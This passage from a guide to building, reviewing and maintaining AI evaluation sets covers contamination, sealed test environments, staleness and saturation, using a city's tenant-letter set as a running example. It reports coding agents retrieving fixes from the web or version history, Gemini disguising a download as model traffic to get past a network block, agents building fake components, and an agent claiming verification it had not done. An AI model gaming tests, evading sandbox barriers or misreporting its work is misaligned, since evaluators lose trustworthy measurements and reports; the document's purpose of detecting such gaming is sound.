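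OpenAI and Anthropic both donated to the third round and had systems in it. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Anthropic's own program, Siege, among the five systems. The foundation also received money from several other sources, including DARPA, the US defence research agency, and says it used the companies' donations only for scientific and outreach work.

Few builders could copy the whole design, because grading ten problems takes about 30 specialists and each round needs new problems. But hiding the systems' names from graders takes almost no effort, and the city could do the same when its lawyers mark the models' letters.

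### What outside bodies offer

A builder or buyer who can't organise a review may find that somebody has already assessed the set. For BetterBench, Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each criterion, from "not mentioned" to "fully met". At least two researchers scored each benchmark separately and then had to agree. The team treats an average of 10 as reasonably good. The scores are on their website, where builders can dispute them.

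These scores mainly measure how well builders design, document and maintain their sets. Reuel and colleagues considered only material that the builders had released, and did not solve the items again. A set could therefore score well on BetterBench and still have many wrong answer keys. The assessment is useful for rejecting sets with no channel for reporting errors or no working code, but a good score doesn't replace a blind solve.

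Epoch AI builds evaluation sets and also publishes analyses of other builders' sets, such as its criticism of GDPval's realism. Its experience building sets is an advantage in reviewing them, but it also means that Epoch AI is assessing competitors.

Governments have concentrated on the people who run tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for third-party evaluators and does not cover how to build an evaluation set. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document, available from Singapore AISI, builds on NIST's January draft, AI 800-2, and adds more detail on how to get the best performance out of a model.

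Some of its advice to evaluators is also good practice for builders, such as defining what a benchmark measures and checking a grading model against human marks. Evaluators should also read the items where possible and keep complete logs, including the grading model's, so that others can check the verdicts.

The network also wants evaluators to keep their own hopes for a result from biasing it. They should adjust prompts and settings on some of the items and use a separate part for the final score, with 20% to 30% of the items as a starting point. The document describes preregistration as best practice, which means agreeing on the experiments and even drafting the report before work on the model begins. This makes it harder for an evaluator to choose the analysis that makes a client look good.

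However, the document doesn't discuss conflicts of interest, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice while working for the company whose model is being tested. The city should therefore require the four kinds of independence in its own contract and use the network's advice for the technical work.

### Reviewing a set that has to stay secret

Secrecy rules out review by the public but not review by outsiders. The owner can let a few people see the items and publish what they find. Suppose that a foundation owns 1,000 secret questions about medicines. It could proceed as follows:

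1. Before the first test, the foundation publishes a digital fingerprint of each item, a short code computed from its text and key. If anyone later changes the item, the code no longer matches. First Proof's encrypted answers served a similar purpose, because the authors could not quietly alter them after seeing what the models wrote.
2. Someone outside the foundation draws 100 items at random. If the owner chose them, it could pick the ones it had checked most carefully.
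3. Pharmacists with no ties to the authors or the tested companies solve the 100 items blind, on a computer that the foundation controls. They sign an agreement to keep the items secret, but it does not cover the number and kinds of errors. They also promise not to work for a developer while the set is in use.
4. The foundation publishes the error rate along with the number of items reviewed, the definition of an error, and the reviewers' names or at least their qualifications and interests.
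5. It keeps a channel open for error reports, and regularly publishes how many it has received and accepted.

If the pharmacists find 4 wrong keys among the 100, the best estimate for the whole set is 4%, but the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%. For a large set, narrowing that range to 2 points on either side would take a sample of roughly 370. Reviewers also have to check the sample properly, as FrontierMath's early underestimate shows.

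A channel for reporting errors works less well for a secret set because so few people can see the items. Item writers, reviewers and graders are the most likely to notice mistakes, so the owner should pay them for valid reports. Developers can also help without seeing the answer keys. If the owner tells a developer which item numbers its model failed, but not why, the developer can ask for a few of them to be rechecked. The owner should limit these requests, since each reply reveals something about a key. It should also recheck some items that the model passed.

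Outsiders still have to trust the reviewers. To make that easier, the foundation could let a professional association, or another body it doesn't fund, choose them. It could also publish the 100 reviewed items after replacing them in the set, so that anyone can repeat the pharmacists' review.

### A disclosure statement

Epoch AI could have avoided much of the trouble over FrontierMath by publishing one page about funding, ownership and access on the first day. Here is such a page for the city's set, with invented details. It includes a few facts the city might prefer to leave out, because readers can take an interest into account only if they know about it.

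| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Set | Tenants' Letters, version 1.0: 300 items, of which 294 count towards the score |
| Owner | The city's housing department, which plans to buy a model and has announced this publicly |
| Funding | 80,000 from the city's budget. Company B, whose model is among the four tested, gave computing time worth 4,000. No payment depends on a score. |
| Authors | Six lawyers employed by the city wrote the answer keys |
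| Access | The authors, four outside lawyers and two technicians have seen the items and keys. No company has received the keys. All four companies' systems received the prompts during the tests. |
| Review | Two outside lawyers solved all 300 items blind. A third settled 41 disagreements, corrected 17 wrong keys and marked 6 items as uncertain, which no longer count. |
| Remaining errors | The local law faculty chose a fourth lawyer, who solved 60 of the 294 items, drawn at random, and found 1 wrong key, since corrected. Before that correction, the error rate could have been as high as about 8%. |
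| Interests | One of the two lawyers who solved all the items gave paid advice to Company C in 2025. The other outside lawyers have no ties to the tested companies. All four received a fixed fee from the city. |
| Tests | City staff ran all four models in the same week with the same instructions. Lawyers marked the replies without knowing which model had written them. |
| Right to publish | The outside lawyers may publish their findings without the city's consent, but not the tenants' letters |
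| Error reports | Anyone may write to the advice office, which answers within 30 days and publishes a list of all corrections |

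## Keeping items unseen and up to date

When the city tested the four models, it sent its prompts to the companies' systems, so copies may now be on servers it does not control. The city also has to expect that some answer keys will become wrong when the law changes.

### How answers reach a model

A developer's crawler can pick up the solution to an item without the item itself, as well as pages that contain both. The fixes for the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are public on the projects' own pages, so a developer who filters out every file of the set may still train on the fixes. For one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the problem report does not ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, in its reasoning, correctly linked the parameter to Django 4.1, apparently from memory of the release notes. Close copies of an item, such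 as a translation or an exam question on a revision website, are harder to filter out than exact copies because their wording differs.

Researchers also leak items by testing models on them. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) examined 212 papers on work with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers had used ChatGPT's web interface, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. Those papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. The count may be too high, because the study assumed that researchers had entered a whole dataset unless they mentioned sampling. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the material the company used. OpenAI's terms for programmers' access ruled out training, so the city's staff should test models only under a contract that does the same, and should never paste a letter into a consumer chatbot.

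Finally, a system with web access can look up the answer during the test, even if its training ended before anyone wrote the item. The model may look up the statute on deposits, as a caseworker would, but finding the tenant's letter alongside its answer key would be a leak.

### Testing what a model remembers

For its February 2026 report on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI built an automatic memory probe:

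1. GPT-5, acting as the questioner, received a task's ID, description, original fix and tests.
2. It questioned another model for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts and sometimes supplying the first words of the reply.
3. After each turn, a judging model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, from "none" to "strong".
4. In strong cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
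5. People reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

All three models tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

Gemini's case is the clearest of the published examples, because it reconstructed the description and the corrected rule for usernames from little more than the task's ID. The GPT-5.2 and Opus examples are less convincing. GPT-5.2 produced the real fix after a hint that Django should not query the database when the username is missing. Its answer included a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention, but a good programmer could have guessed much of this. Opus quoted a comment from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word, but the fix had deleted that comment, so Opus may have remembered the project's old code rather than the task.

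OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, or how much this raised the scores. A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model never trained on the test items. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some providers block replies that closely match training text, and that a model can benefit from having trained on an item without being able to reproduce it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure both what models remember and the effect of that memory. They revealed each problem report to a model piece by piece, and experts judged whether its replies contained details it had not yet been shown. For every model, they found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the fix or the tests.

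The researchers then disguised the tasks by rewording the reports, renaming the projects' files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting passages near the fault without changing what the code does. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite.

| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
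| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks from SWE-rebench | 17.3% | 17.3% |

New names caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the report had almost no effect. SWE-rebench keeps adding recent tasks, and the 110 in the last row are newer than GPT-5.4-mini. Chen and colleagues conclude from the unchanged score that the disguise itself does not make tasks harder.

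That conclusion rests on few successes. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on SWE-bench Verified. A similar loss on the newer tasks would have been four or five of its 19 passes, a difference small enough for chance to hide. The new names also keep a model from using knowledge that a programmer may legitimately have. Someone who has worked with Django for years finds a fault in it faster than a newcomer does, even without having seen the fix. The drops therefore measure familiarity with famous projects, which is only partly memory of the test items.

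### Answers looked up during the test

In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported how often coding agents look up the fix. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an auditing agent that read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro without seeing which had passed. Opus found the fix on the public web in 57% of the attempts. In 9%, it searched the project's version history, included in the test environment, for the later change that repaired the fault. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the attempts that passed.

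Cursor then removed the history, blocked most of the internet and ran the tests again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models. Cursor has a reason to publicise a rival's shortcuts because it sells a competing model, although it also published Composer's larger drop. It also promotes its own private test set as a better alternative.

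Opus could apparently have solved most of the 63% without retrieving the fix. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, but blocking the sources lowered its score by only 14. If the lost points all came from those tasks, Opus solved about three quarters of them without the fix. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, but still solved 237 of them (68%) with the site blocked.

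The frequency of lookups also depends on the setup. Cursor saw more of them when it told agents to work without stopping. Opus 5 had open network access on the revised SWE-bench Pro but contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs.

The same problem affects questions in plain text. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's search agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical sets. They distinguished pages that only identified the set, pages with the question or its source text, and pages with both the question and the answer. The agent came across the answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set made from medical entrance exams, and about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA.

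On MedMCQA questions where the agent found the answer, it got 97.5% right, compared with 84.4% where it found only pages that identified the set. If the two groups of questions were equally hard, a gain of 13 points on a quarter of the questions would add about 3 points to the total score. Wang and colleagues estimate that the largest effect on any of the six sets was 4%. Other agents may benefit more. On another set, MedQA, Tongyi found the answer for about 3% of the questions, while Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

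### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set on the builder's own computers | Crawlers, and developers who would train on the items | Leaks by insiders; models that run only on their developer's servers |
| Semi-private set: unpublished, but the builder sends the prompts to companies' servers | Crawlers | The companies have the prompts, and only their terms stop them from training on them |
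| Canary string or password | Accidental training on the original files | Copies without the string, and solutions published elsewhere |
| Sealed environment | Most lookups during the test | Memory from training, and gaps in the seal |
| Logs of searches and opened files | Lookups that nobody would otherwise notice | Memory, and systems that hide their steps |

Secrecy works best for items that never had a public solution, such as the city's letters. It works less well for a task copied from a public project, however carefully the builder guards the prompt. Secrecy also does not keep a set difficult, and private sets seem to saturate about as often as public ones.

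OpenAI recommends password-protecting published evaluation sets and strictly filtering training data for canary strings, which are unique markers placed in evaluation files. A canary string can also reveal a leak, because a model that completes the string from its first few characters has probably trained on a file containing it. But the string is lost when somebody copies a single question into a forum, and questions built from existing public code, such as fixes to Django, have answers online that never carried one.

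Sealing starts with hiding the project's version history from the agent. Jain describes how Cursor replaced the history with a single entry before each run and restored the original only for grading. Cursor also blocked network access except to a list of sites that supply software packages. Some of these sites may offer a later version of the same project that contains the fix, so the list has to exclude any that do. The locked version of SWE-bench Pro is stricter and lets the agent connect only to the model.

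Agents sometimes try to get past these barriers. Dan and colleagues saw Gemini disguise a download request as traffic to the model, but the barrier blocked it. When agents could not download a missing software component, some built a fake one outside the project. Their changes passed in their own environment but failed when the researchers graded them in a clean copy. Material that gives away the answer may also need to be removed from the items themselves. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) describes a coding set with 56 tasks closed to the public network. For tasks on speeding up code, it removes the routines that the agent must write and the versions of those routines for other processors.

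Blocking network access changes what the score means, since programmers use the web at work. If a set is meant to measure research skills, the builder has to leave the network open and rely on unpublished items and logs. The logs need careful reading. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that stated an artwork's place on a list and claimed to have verified it, although the page had returned only the introduction. The agent passed, but the log doesn't show that it had found the answer anywhere. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, by contrast, an agent adjusted its output to match a leaked beginning of the answer.

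Developers can run such checks on their own models. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, states that all four agent benchmarks it used let agents find solutions in the version history or on the web. The developers removed the history, had a model and people check the runs for cheating, and found no significant amount. This result would be more credible if an outsider had read the logs.

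### Three kinds of staleness

A secret item can still go out of date, and each kind of change needs its own test.

| What has changed | Test | Example from the city |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | An expert answers the item as of today, without seeing the old key | A new law gives landlords 21 days to return a deposit instead of 30 |
| Software | Run the reference solution and an empty answer again | After an update, the case database rejects entries in the old format |
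| Uses | Compare the set with a fresh random sample of real requests | Rent increases grow from 20% to 35% of the letters |

Under the new law, the correct date in the deposit item would move from 2 April to 24 March. If each source note names the rule behind the answer, the lawyers can pick out the affected items as soon as a rule changes, without solving every item again each month. Once a year, they can solve a random sample blind to catch any affected items they missed. They could also keep the old answer by stating the year in the letter, but then the item would test whether a model knows superseded law.

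Mismatched software versions can be harder to notice than a broken link. Jain mentions a 2019 task about a fault in the program jq. The test environment contained a newer version in which the fault no longer occurred, so the agent concluded that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. The software that runs the agents can also become incompatible with the task environments over time. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of their environments before two common agent programs would install.

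A change in use can alter the score even if every answer key is still correct. Suppose a model scores 85% on letters about deposits, 80% on repairs, 55% on rent increases and 70% on evictions. If these topics used to make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of letters, its weighted score was 76%. If the shares are now 30%, 25%, 35% and 10%, it is about 72%. The city can correct for this by changing the weights, but if tenants start asking about something the set lacks, such as charging points for electric cars, the city needs to add new letters.

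### Rolling sets

A rolling set keeps adding dated items so that users can test a model on those that appeared after its training data ends. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) describe a set of about 1,000 questions based on recent competitions, papers, news articles and datasets. They planned to replace a sixth of the questions every month, to renew the whole set in about six months. Each month's new questions stay private until the following month. The second update replaced 132 questions, somewhat less than a sixth.

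The team keeps running costs modest by ranking at most 50 models and testing them on about 200 questions a month. It also uses programs to write many of the questions, for instance by inserting spelling mistakes into new abstracts. Questions in other subjects cost more to prepare. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of problems from programming contests, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had olympiad medallists annotate every problem.

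LiveBench replaces its oldest and easiest tasks first. This keeps the set difficult, but a lower score on a later release may come from harder questions. Epoch AI notes in its description of the set that scores can be compared within a release, where the tasks and the scoring are fixed.

Some evidence suggests that models score lower on unseen items. White and colleagues cite studies in which models did far worse on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, that appeared after their training data ended. On older problems, models did better the more often a problem appeared on GitHub. Other contest sets have shown little sign of such an effect, so each builder has to check their own set.

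A drop after the cutoff is not proof by itself, since the newer problems may simply be harder. A model with an earlier cutoff helps to separate the two explanations. In this invented example, model P's training data ends in December and model Q's in June:

| | Problems from January to June | Problems from July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 50% | 48% |
| Model Q | 62% | 49% |

P was trained on neither group and scores 2 points lower on the second, which is slightly harder for it. Q scores 13 points lower on the second, which suggests that about 11 points of its score on the earlier problems came from exposure to them in training.

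*AntiLeakBench* (2024) argues that newly published material does not always contain new information. A competition may reuse an old problem, and a news article may repeat a fact that was already in models' training data. *AntiLeakBench* automatically builds its questions around facts that have recently changed, which keeps the questions new and the answer keys current but limits the set to one kind of knowledge.

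Researchers can check fixed public sets in a similar way. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes retro-holdout sets, which researchers write to resemble an existing public set. If a model does much better on the public items than on equally hard new ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. Most of the work is in showing that the two sets are equally hard.

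A rolling evaluation set stays current only if someone keeps adding new items. LiveCodeBench collects contest problems and sorts them by date. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, its latest public release as of 10 July 2026 was still version 6, with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Training data that runs into 2026 could include all of them. Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs the set on new models because scores have saturated, with the best at 90.5%.

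Other benchmarks were still adding items in 2026. SWE-rebench had a release for March, and LiveMathematicianBench, which turns new mathematics papers into multiple-choice questions every month, lists its last update as 23 March 2026. The UK AI Security Institute still describes LiveBench as completely refreshed every six months. Anyone relying on such a schedule should compare the date of the newest item with the model's training cutoff.

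Forecasting questions are about events that have not happened yet. If the city asked in October whether the council would raise the rent limit by the end of the year, there would be no answer key for a model to memorise or find. The model outputs a probability, and a common scoring rule squares the difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower is better. The builder has to wait for the results and needs many questions, because a good forecaster can be unlucky on a few. These questions measure forecasting, so they are a poor substitute for the tenants' letters.

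### Corrected versions

Some builders leave a set unchanged until they have collected enough errors to justify a new version.

| Method | Interval | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling set | LiveBench: a sixth per month | Fresh sources, and new tests of up to 50 models | Scores from different releases don't match |
| Forecasting questions | Whenever the builder likes | Waiting for the outcome | Only forecasting skill |
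| Partial replacement | For example, a third per year | New items with blind solves | The remaining items keep ageing |
| Corrected version | When enough errors have turned up | SWE-bench Pro: 404 hours of engineers' time, about two hours per flagged task | The items are as exposed as before |

Correcting an item does not undo a model's earlier exposure to it. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the projects and fixes behind SWE-bench Pro are older than the models they tested.

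Corrections can also raise scores in two ways. Repairing the grader can turn a failure into a pass without any change in the model's work. For example, two models lost 44 runs because the old grading software for SWE-bench Pro crashed when an agent had edited a certain file. Repairing the instructions can raise scores by changing what models write. In either case, a higher score on version 2 than on version 1 is not evidence that models have improved, and the same applies to FrontierMath's second version.

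Changing the scoring rule can make results incomparable even if every item stays the same. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline for its games from the second-best human to the median human, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*. If the second-best person needs 10 actions for a level and the median person needs 14, a system that needs 20 scores (10/20)² = 25% under the old baseline and (14/20)² = 49% under the new one. ARC Prize published the change with its date and gives every version of a game its own code, so readers can tell which results are comparable. Google archives results by version for its Android programming test, which Android Developers updated to 2.0 in September 2026.

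Readers can use version numbers to see which scores they should not compare, but not to work out how the models would have compared on the same version. In mid-June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another coding set, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from version histories. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Part of the change may come from removing an unfair advantage and part from the choice of tasks, but the totals alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

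### Comparing models across versions

Suppose a builder updates a 1,000-item test set but keeps 400 anchor items unchanged. Model A scored 70% on version 1, and model B scores 62% on version 2. These totals aren't directly comparable because the other 600 items differ. On the 400 anchor items, A gets 66% and B gets 74%.

| | Model A, version 1 | Model B, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 anchor items | 66% | 74% |
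| 600 other items | 73% | 54% |
| Total | 70% | 62% |

B is therefore the stronger model on the items both answered, and its total is lower because the new items are evidently much harder than those they replaced. If we treat the two results as independent, the 8-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

With only 50 anchor items, the margin would be about 18 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models item by item would narrow the margin, but only to about 12 points if they disagreed on a fifth of the items.

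The builder can also use the anchor items to estimate the missing scores roughly. A model that scores p has odds of success of p / (1 − p). On the anchor items, A's odds are 0.66 / 0.34 = 1.94 and B's are 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85, or 1.47 times A's. If the same ratio holds for version 1 as a whole, where A scored 70%, B's odds there would be 1.47 × 0.70 / 0.30 = 3.43, a score of about 77%. By the same method, A would get about 53% on version 2. The estimate fails if B's advantage is limited to the kinds of task among the anchor items, so these should resemble the whole set in topic and difficulty. A repaired item cannot serve as an anchor, because the two models would have answered different versions of it.

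Anchor items also leak as they age. Suppose 60 of the 400 had reached B's training data and B got all of them right. B would then have solved 236 of the other 340, or 69%. If A scored 66% on those 340 too, its deficit would be 3 points, well within chance error. The builder can check for leaks by seeing whether newer models have improved much more on the anchor items than on new items of similar difficulty. Keeping the anchor items private helps, as does replacing each after two or three versions, but linking version 1 to version 3 through version 2 then adds the chance errors of both links.

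The most direct solution is to run A on version 2. The builder should do this when version 2 comes out, because companies withdraw old models. The builder should also keep every model's result on every item for future comparisons that aren't yet planned.

A yearly update is probably enough for the city, with an extra check whenever the law changes. The city could replace 94 of the 294 items that count towards the score with letters from the latest archive and keep the other 200 as anchor items. At scores around 75%, those 200 would give a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points on the difference between two models. Running last year's model on all the new letters in the same week would add information and cost little, if the company still offers that model.

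## Measuring saturation and deciding when to retire a set

After a few yearly updates, the city may find that every model it tests gets more than 90% of the items right. This could mean that the models can now do the job, or that the set can no longer show which of them does it better. The city should decide what it will do in either case before it sees the scores, because by then its lawyers will have put years of work into the set and the top-ranked company will want the city to keep using it.

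### Putting a number on saturation

Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation across 60 evaluation sets. They reviewed 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept text-only sets that appeared in at least five reports and had usable public rankings. They then added others to fill gaps, such as sets in several languages. A team of 23 researchers recorded each set's age, size, authorship and other properties. The paper first appeared in February 2026, and the final version is in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

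Akhtar and colleagues call a set saturated, rather than stagnated, when its scores don't reliably distinguish the leading models and are also close to the highest level the set allows. They give the first ARC-AGI puzzles as an example of a stagnated set that later separated models again.

They calculate an index of saturation in four steps:

1. Take the scores of the best model, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅.
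2. Calculate the standard error of the gap between them, √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m), where m is the effective number of items.
3. Divide the gap by this standard error to get R.
4. Calculate the index, S = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, which means the gap is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

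The result depends heavily on m. Akhtar and colleagues set m to the square root of the number of items, so a set of 1,000 items counts as if it had about 32. Their sets range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest to dominate the results.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 90%. If m is 32, the standard error is 7.2 points, R is 0.28 and the index is 0.93, which indicates very high saturation. If m is 1,000, the same scores give a standard error of 1.3 points, an R of 1.56 and an index of 0.09, which indicates low saturation.

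Real sets shift just as much. Akhtar and colleagues give detailed figures for five of them, and the last column shows the index recalculated with every item.

| Set | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Index with reduced size | Index with full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
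| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

All five change category on the paper's five-category scale, which runs from very low to very high. Of the 60 sets, only 18.3% stay in the same category when the full size replaces the reduced one. The order of the sets changes much less (correlation 0.92). The index can therefore show that one set is more saturated than another, but any count of saturated sets depends on the choice of m.

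Neither size is clearly right. With the reduced size, the 11.4-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam is only 1.23 standard errors, too small to pass the paper's test of statistical significance. With all 2,500 questions, it is nearly 9 standard errors. But at the full size, five equally good models would still get slightly different scores by luck. If their chance errors were independent, the gap between the highest and the lowest would typically give an R of about 1.6 and an index of about 0.07, so the set would count as hardly saturated even though the models were equal. A builder who has the models' results on every item can avoid choosing between the two sizes by comparing the models item by item.

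### What the 60 sets show

With the reduced size, Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 sets. In 14 of those 29, the index was at least 0.9. The top scores in these sets are close together, but in some sets they are far from perfect. On LiveBench, for example, the leading models were bunched at about 79%, which the researchers describe as stagnation. The index cannot distinguish such sets from ones that models have nearly solved, because the researchers treat the best score so far as the ceiling, which the best model always reaches.

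Private sets were about as saturated as public ones, but there were too few of them to support the conference slides' claim that secrecy does not prevent saturation. The June 2026 version counted 8 private and 52 public sets, and the latest version counts 4 and 56. If two of four private sets were saturated, the true rate for private sets could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

Sets written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones. Crowdsourced sets were older on average, which explains part of the difference, but the researchers report that expert-written sets were less saturated even at similar ages. They list ARC-AGI as unsaturated despite long exposure, but five models in OpenAI's September 2026 table have since scored between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version and between 89.2% and 95.0% on its second.

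Age also explains why multilingual sets were less saturated, since they were 16 months younger on average. Open-ended questions resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice ones.

In a joint analysis of all these properties, a set's age and size had the most consistent effects. The benefit of size is partly built into the index, because its formula includes the number of items. If the first and fifth models score 92% and 90%, the index is 0.98 for a set of 100 items, 0.93 for 1,000 and 0.78 for 10,000. Larger sets would therefore appear less saturated even if their scores were bunched just as tightly. To show that scores on larger sets take longer to bunch, the researchers would have to compare the gaps between scores in percentage points.

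### FrontierMath Tier 4 over fourteen months

The hardest tier of FrontierMath went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in little more than a year. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. The next scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers the original set, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The May 2026 score is from AgentWiki, an online reference work, and the June score is from the blog of Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency.

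| Date | System | Score | Version of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | Original |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | about 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

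In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could use per problem to ten times its previous level, because more and more models were reaching it. Google's co-mathematician coordinates several AI agents, so its score is not directly comparable with those of single models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 19% on its own.

The largest jump, from 48% to 88%, coincides with the correction of the set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the update, which corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a model could have scored at most 62% on the original set by solving problems correctly, and 48% would have been more than three quarters of that. The true ceiling was probably higher, because not every fault in a problem makes a model lose the point. Still, some of the apparent jump in ability came from repairing the problems.

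Leaked answers probably do not explain the earlier gains. OpenAI had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems in the original tier, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 and 11 of the 20. If OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it had, the model would probably have solved a larger share of those than of the held-out ones.

The corrected tier has 41 private problems. Astra solved 40 of them (97.6%) and Fable 5 solved 36 (87.8%). Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable 5 solved, their results differ on only four problems. When two equally good models differ on four problems, the same model solves all four about one time in eight.

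OpenAI called the tier saturated, and QbitAI reports that Epoch AI did too after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Yet the five models in OpenAI's table score between 73.2% and 97.6%, which gives an index of only 0.18, even with the reduced size. The tier can still separate Astra from the weakest of the five, but it has almost no room to show that Astra's successor is better. A builder therefore needs to check how far the best model is from a perfect score, as well as how far the other models are behind it.

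### Three plateaus that look alike

In OpenAI's September table, six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions, so each model misses about 8 to 15 questions. The models may have mastered the material, they may have reached the ceiling set by errors in the questions or answer key, or 198 questions may be too few to reveal a real difference between them. Each explanation calls for a different response.

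| Explanation | Items the models still fail | Experts solve those items blind | New items of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability mastered | Different ones from run to run | The keys hold up | Scores stay about as high |
| Error ceiling reached | The same ones for most models, often with the same answer | Many keys turn out to be wrong | Scores rise if the new keys are sound |
| Too few items | A handful, different for each model | The keys hold up | Gaps between models become clear |

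Checking the answer keys first makes sense because experts need to review only the few items that the best models fail, plus a random sample of the rest. If 6 of the 198 GPQA questions had wrong keys, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 97%, so a model at 96% would have almost nothing left to gain. OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified before it stopped reporting scores on that set.

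If the keys are sound, the next step is to write new items from the same sampling frame, because a perfect score on old items can be misleading. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen the older flaws in training, so it built a version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. On that version, Astra scored 39.0%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop, but in either case the 100% did not show that Astra had mastered the skill.

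The remaining possibility is that real differences are too small for the set to detect. Near the top of the scale, adding similar items is an inefficient way to detect them. Suppose two models disagree on 5% of the items and one is truly 1 percentage point better. A builder would need about 3,900 items for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If harder items made the same models disagree 30% of the time and widened the gap to 6 points, about 650 would be enough.

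Repeated runs also help with the diagnosis. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs on the original Tier 4, but it solved only four problems both times. On a set this small, a single run can make a model look better or worse than an equally capable one.

### Choosing what to do next

Scores that level off at a high level on a sound set can be good news because, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, the models may have mastered the task. The city built its set to find out whether a model could draft correct replies to tenants. If five models can, the city has its answer and can choose among them on price.

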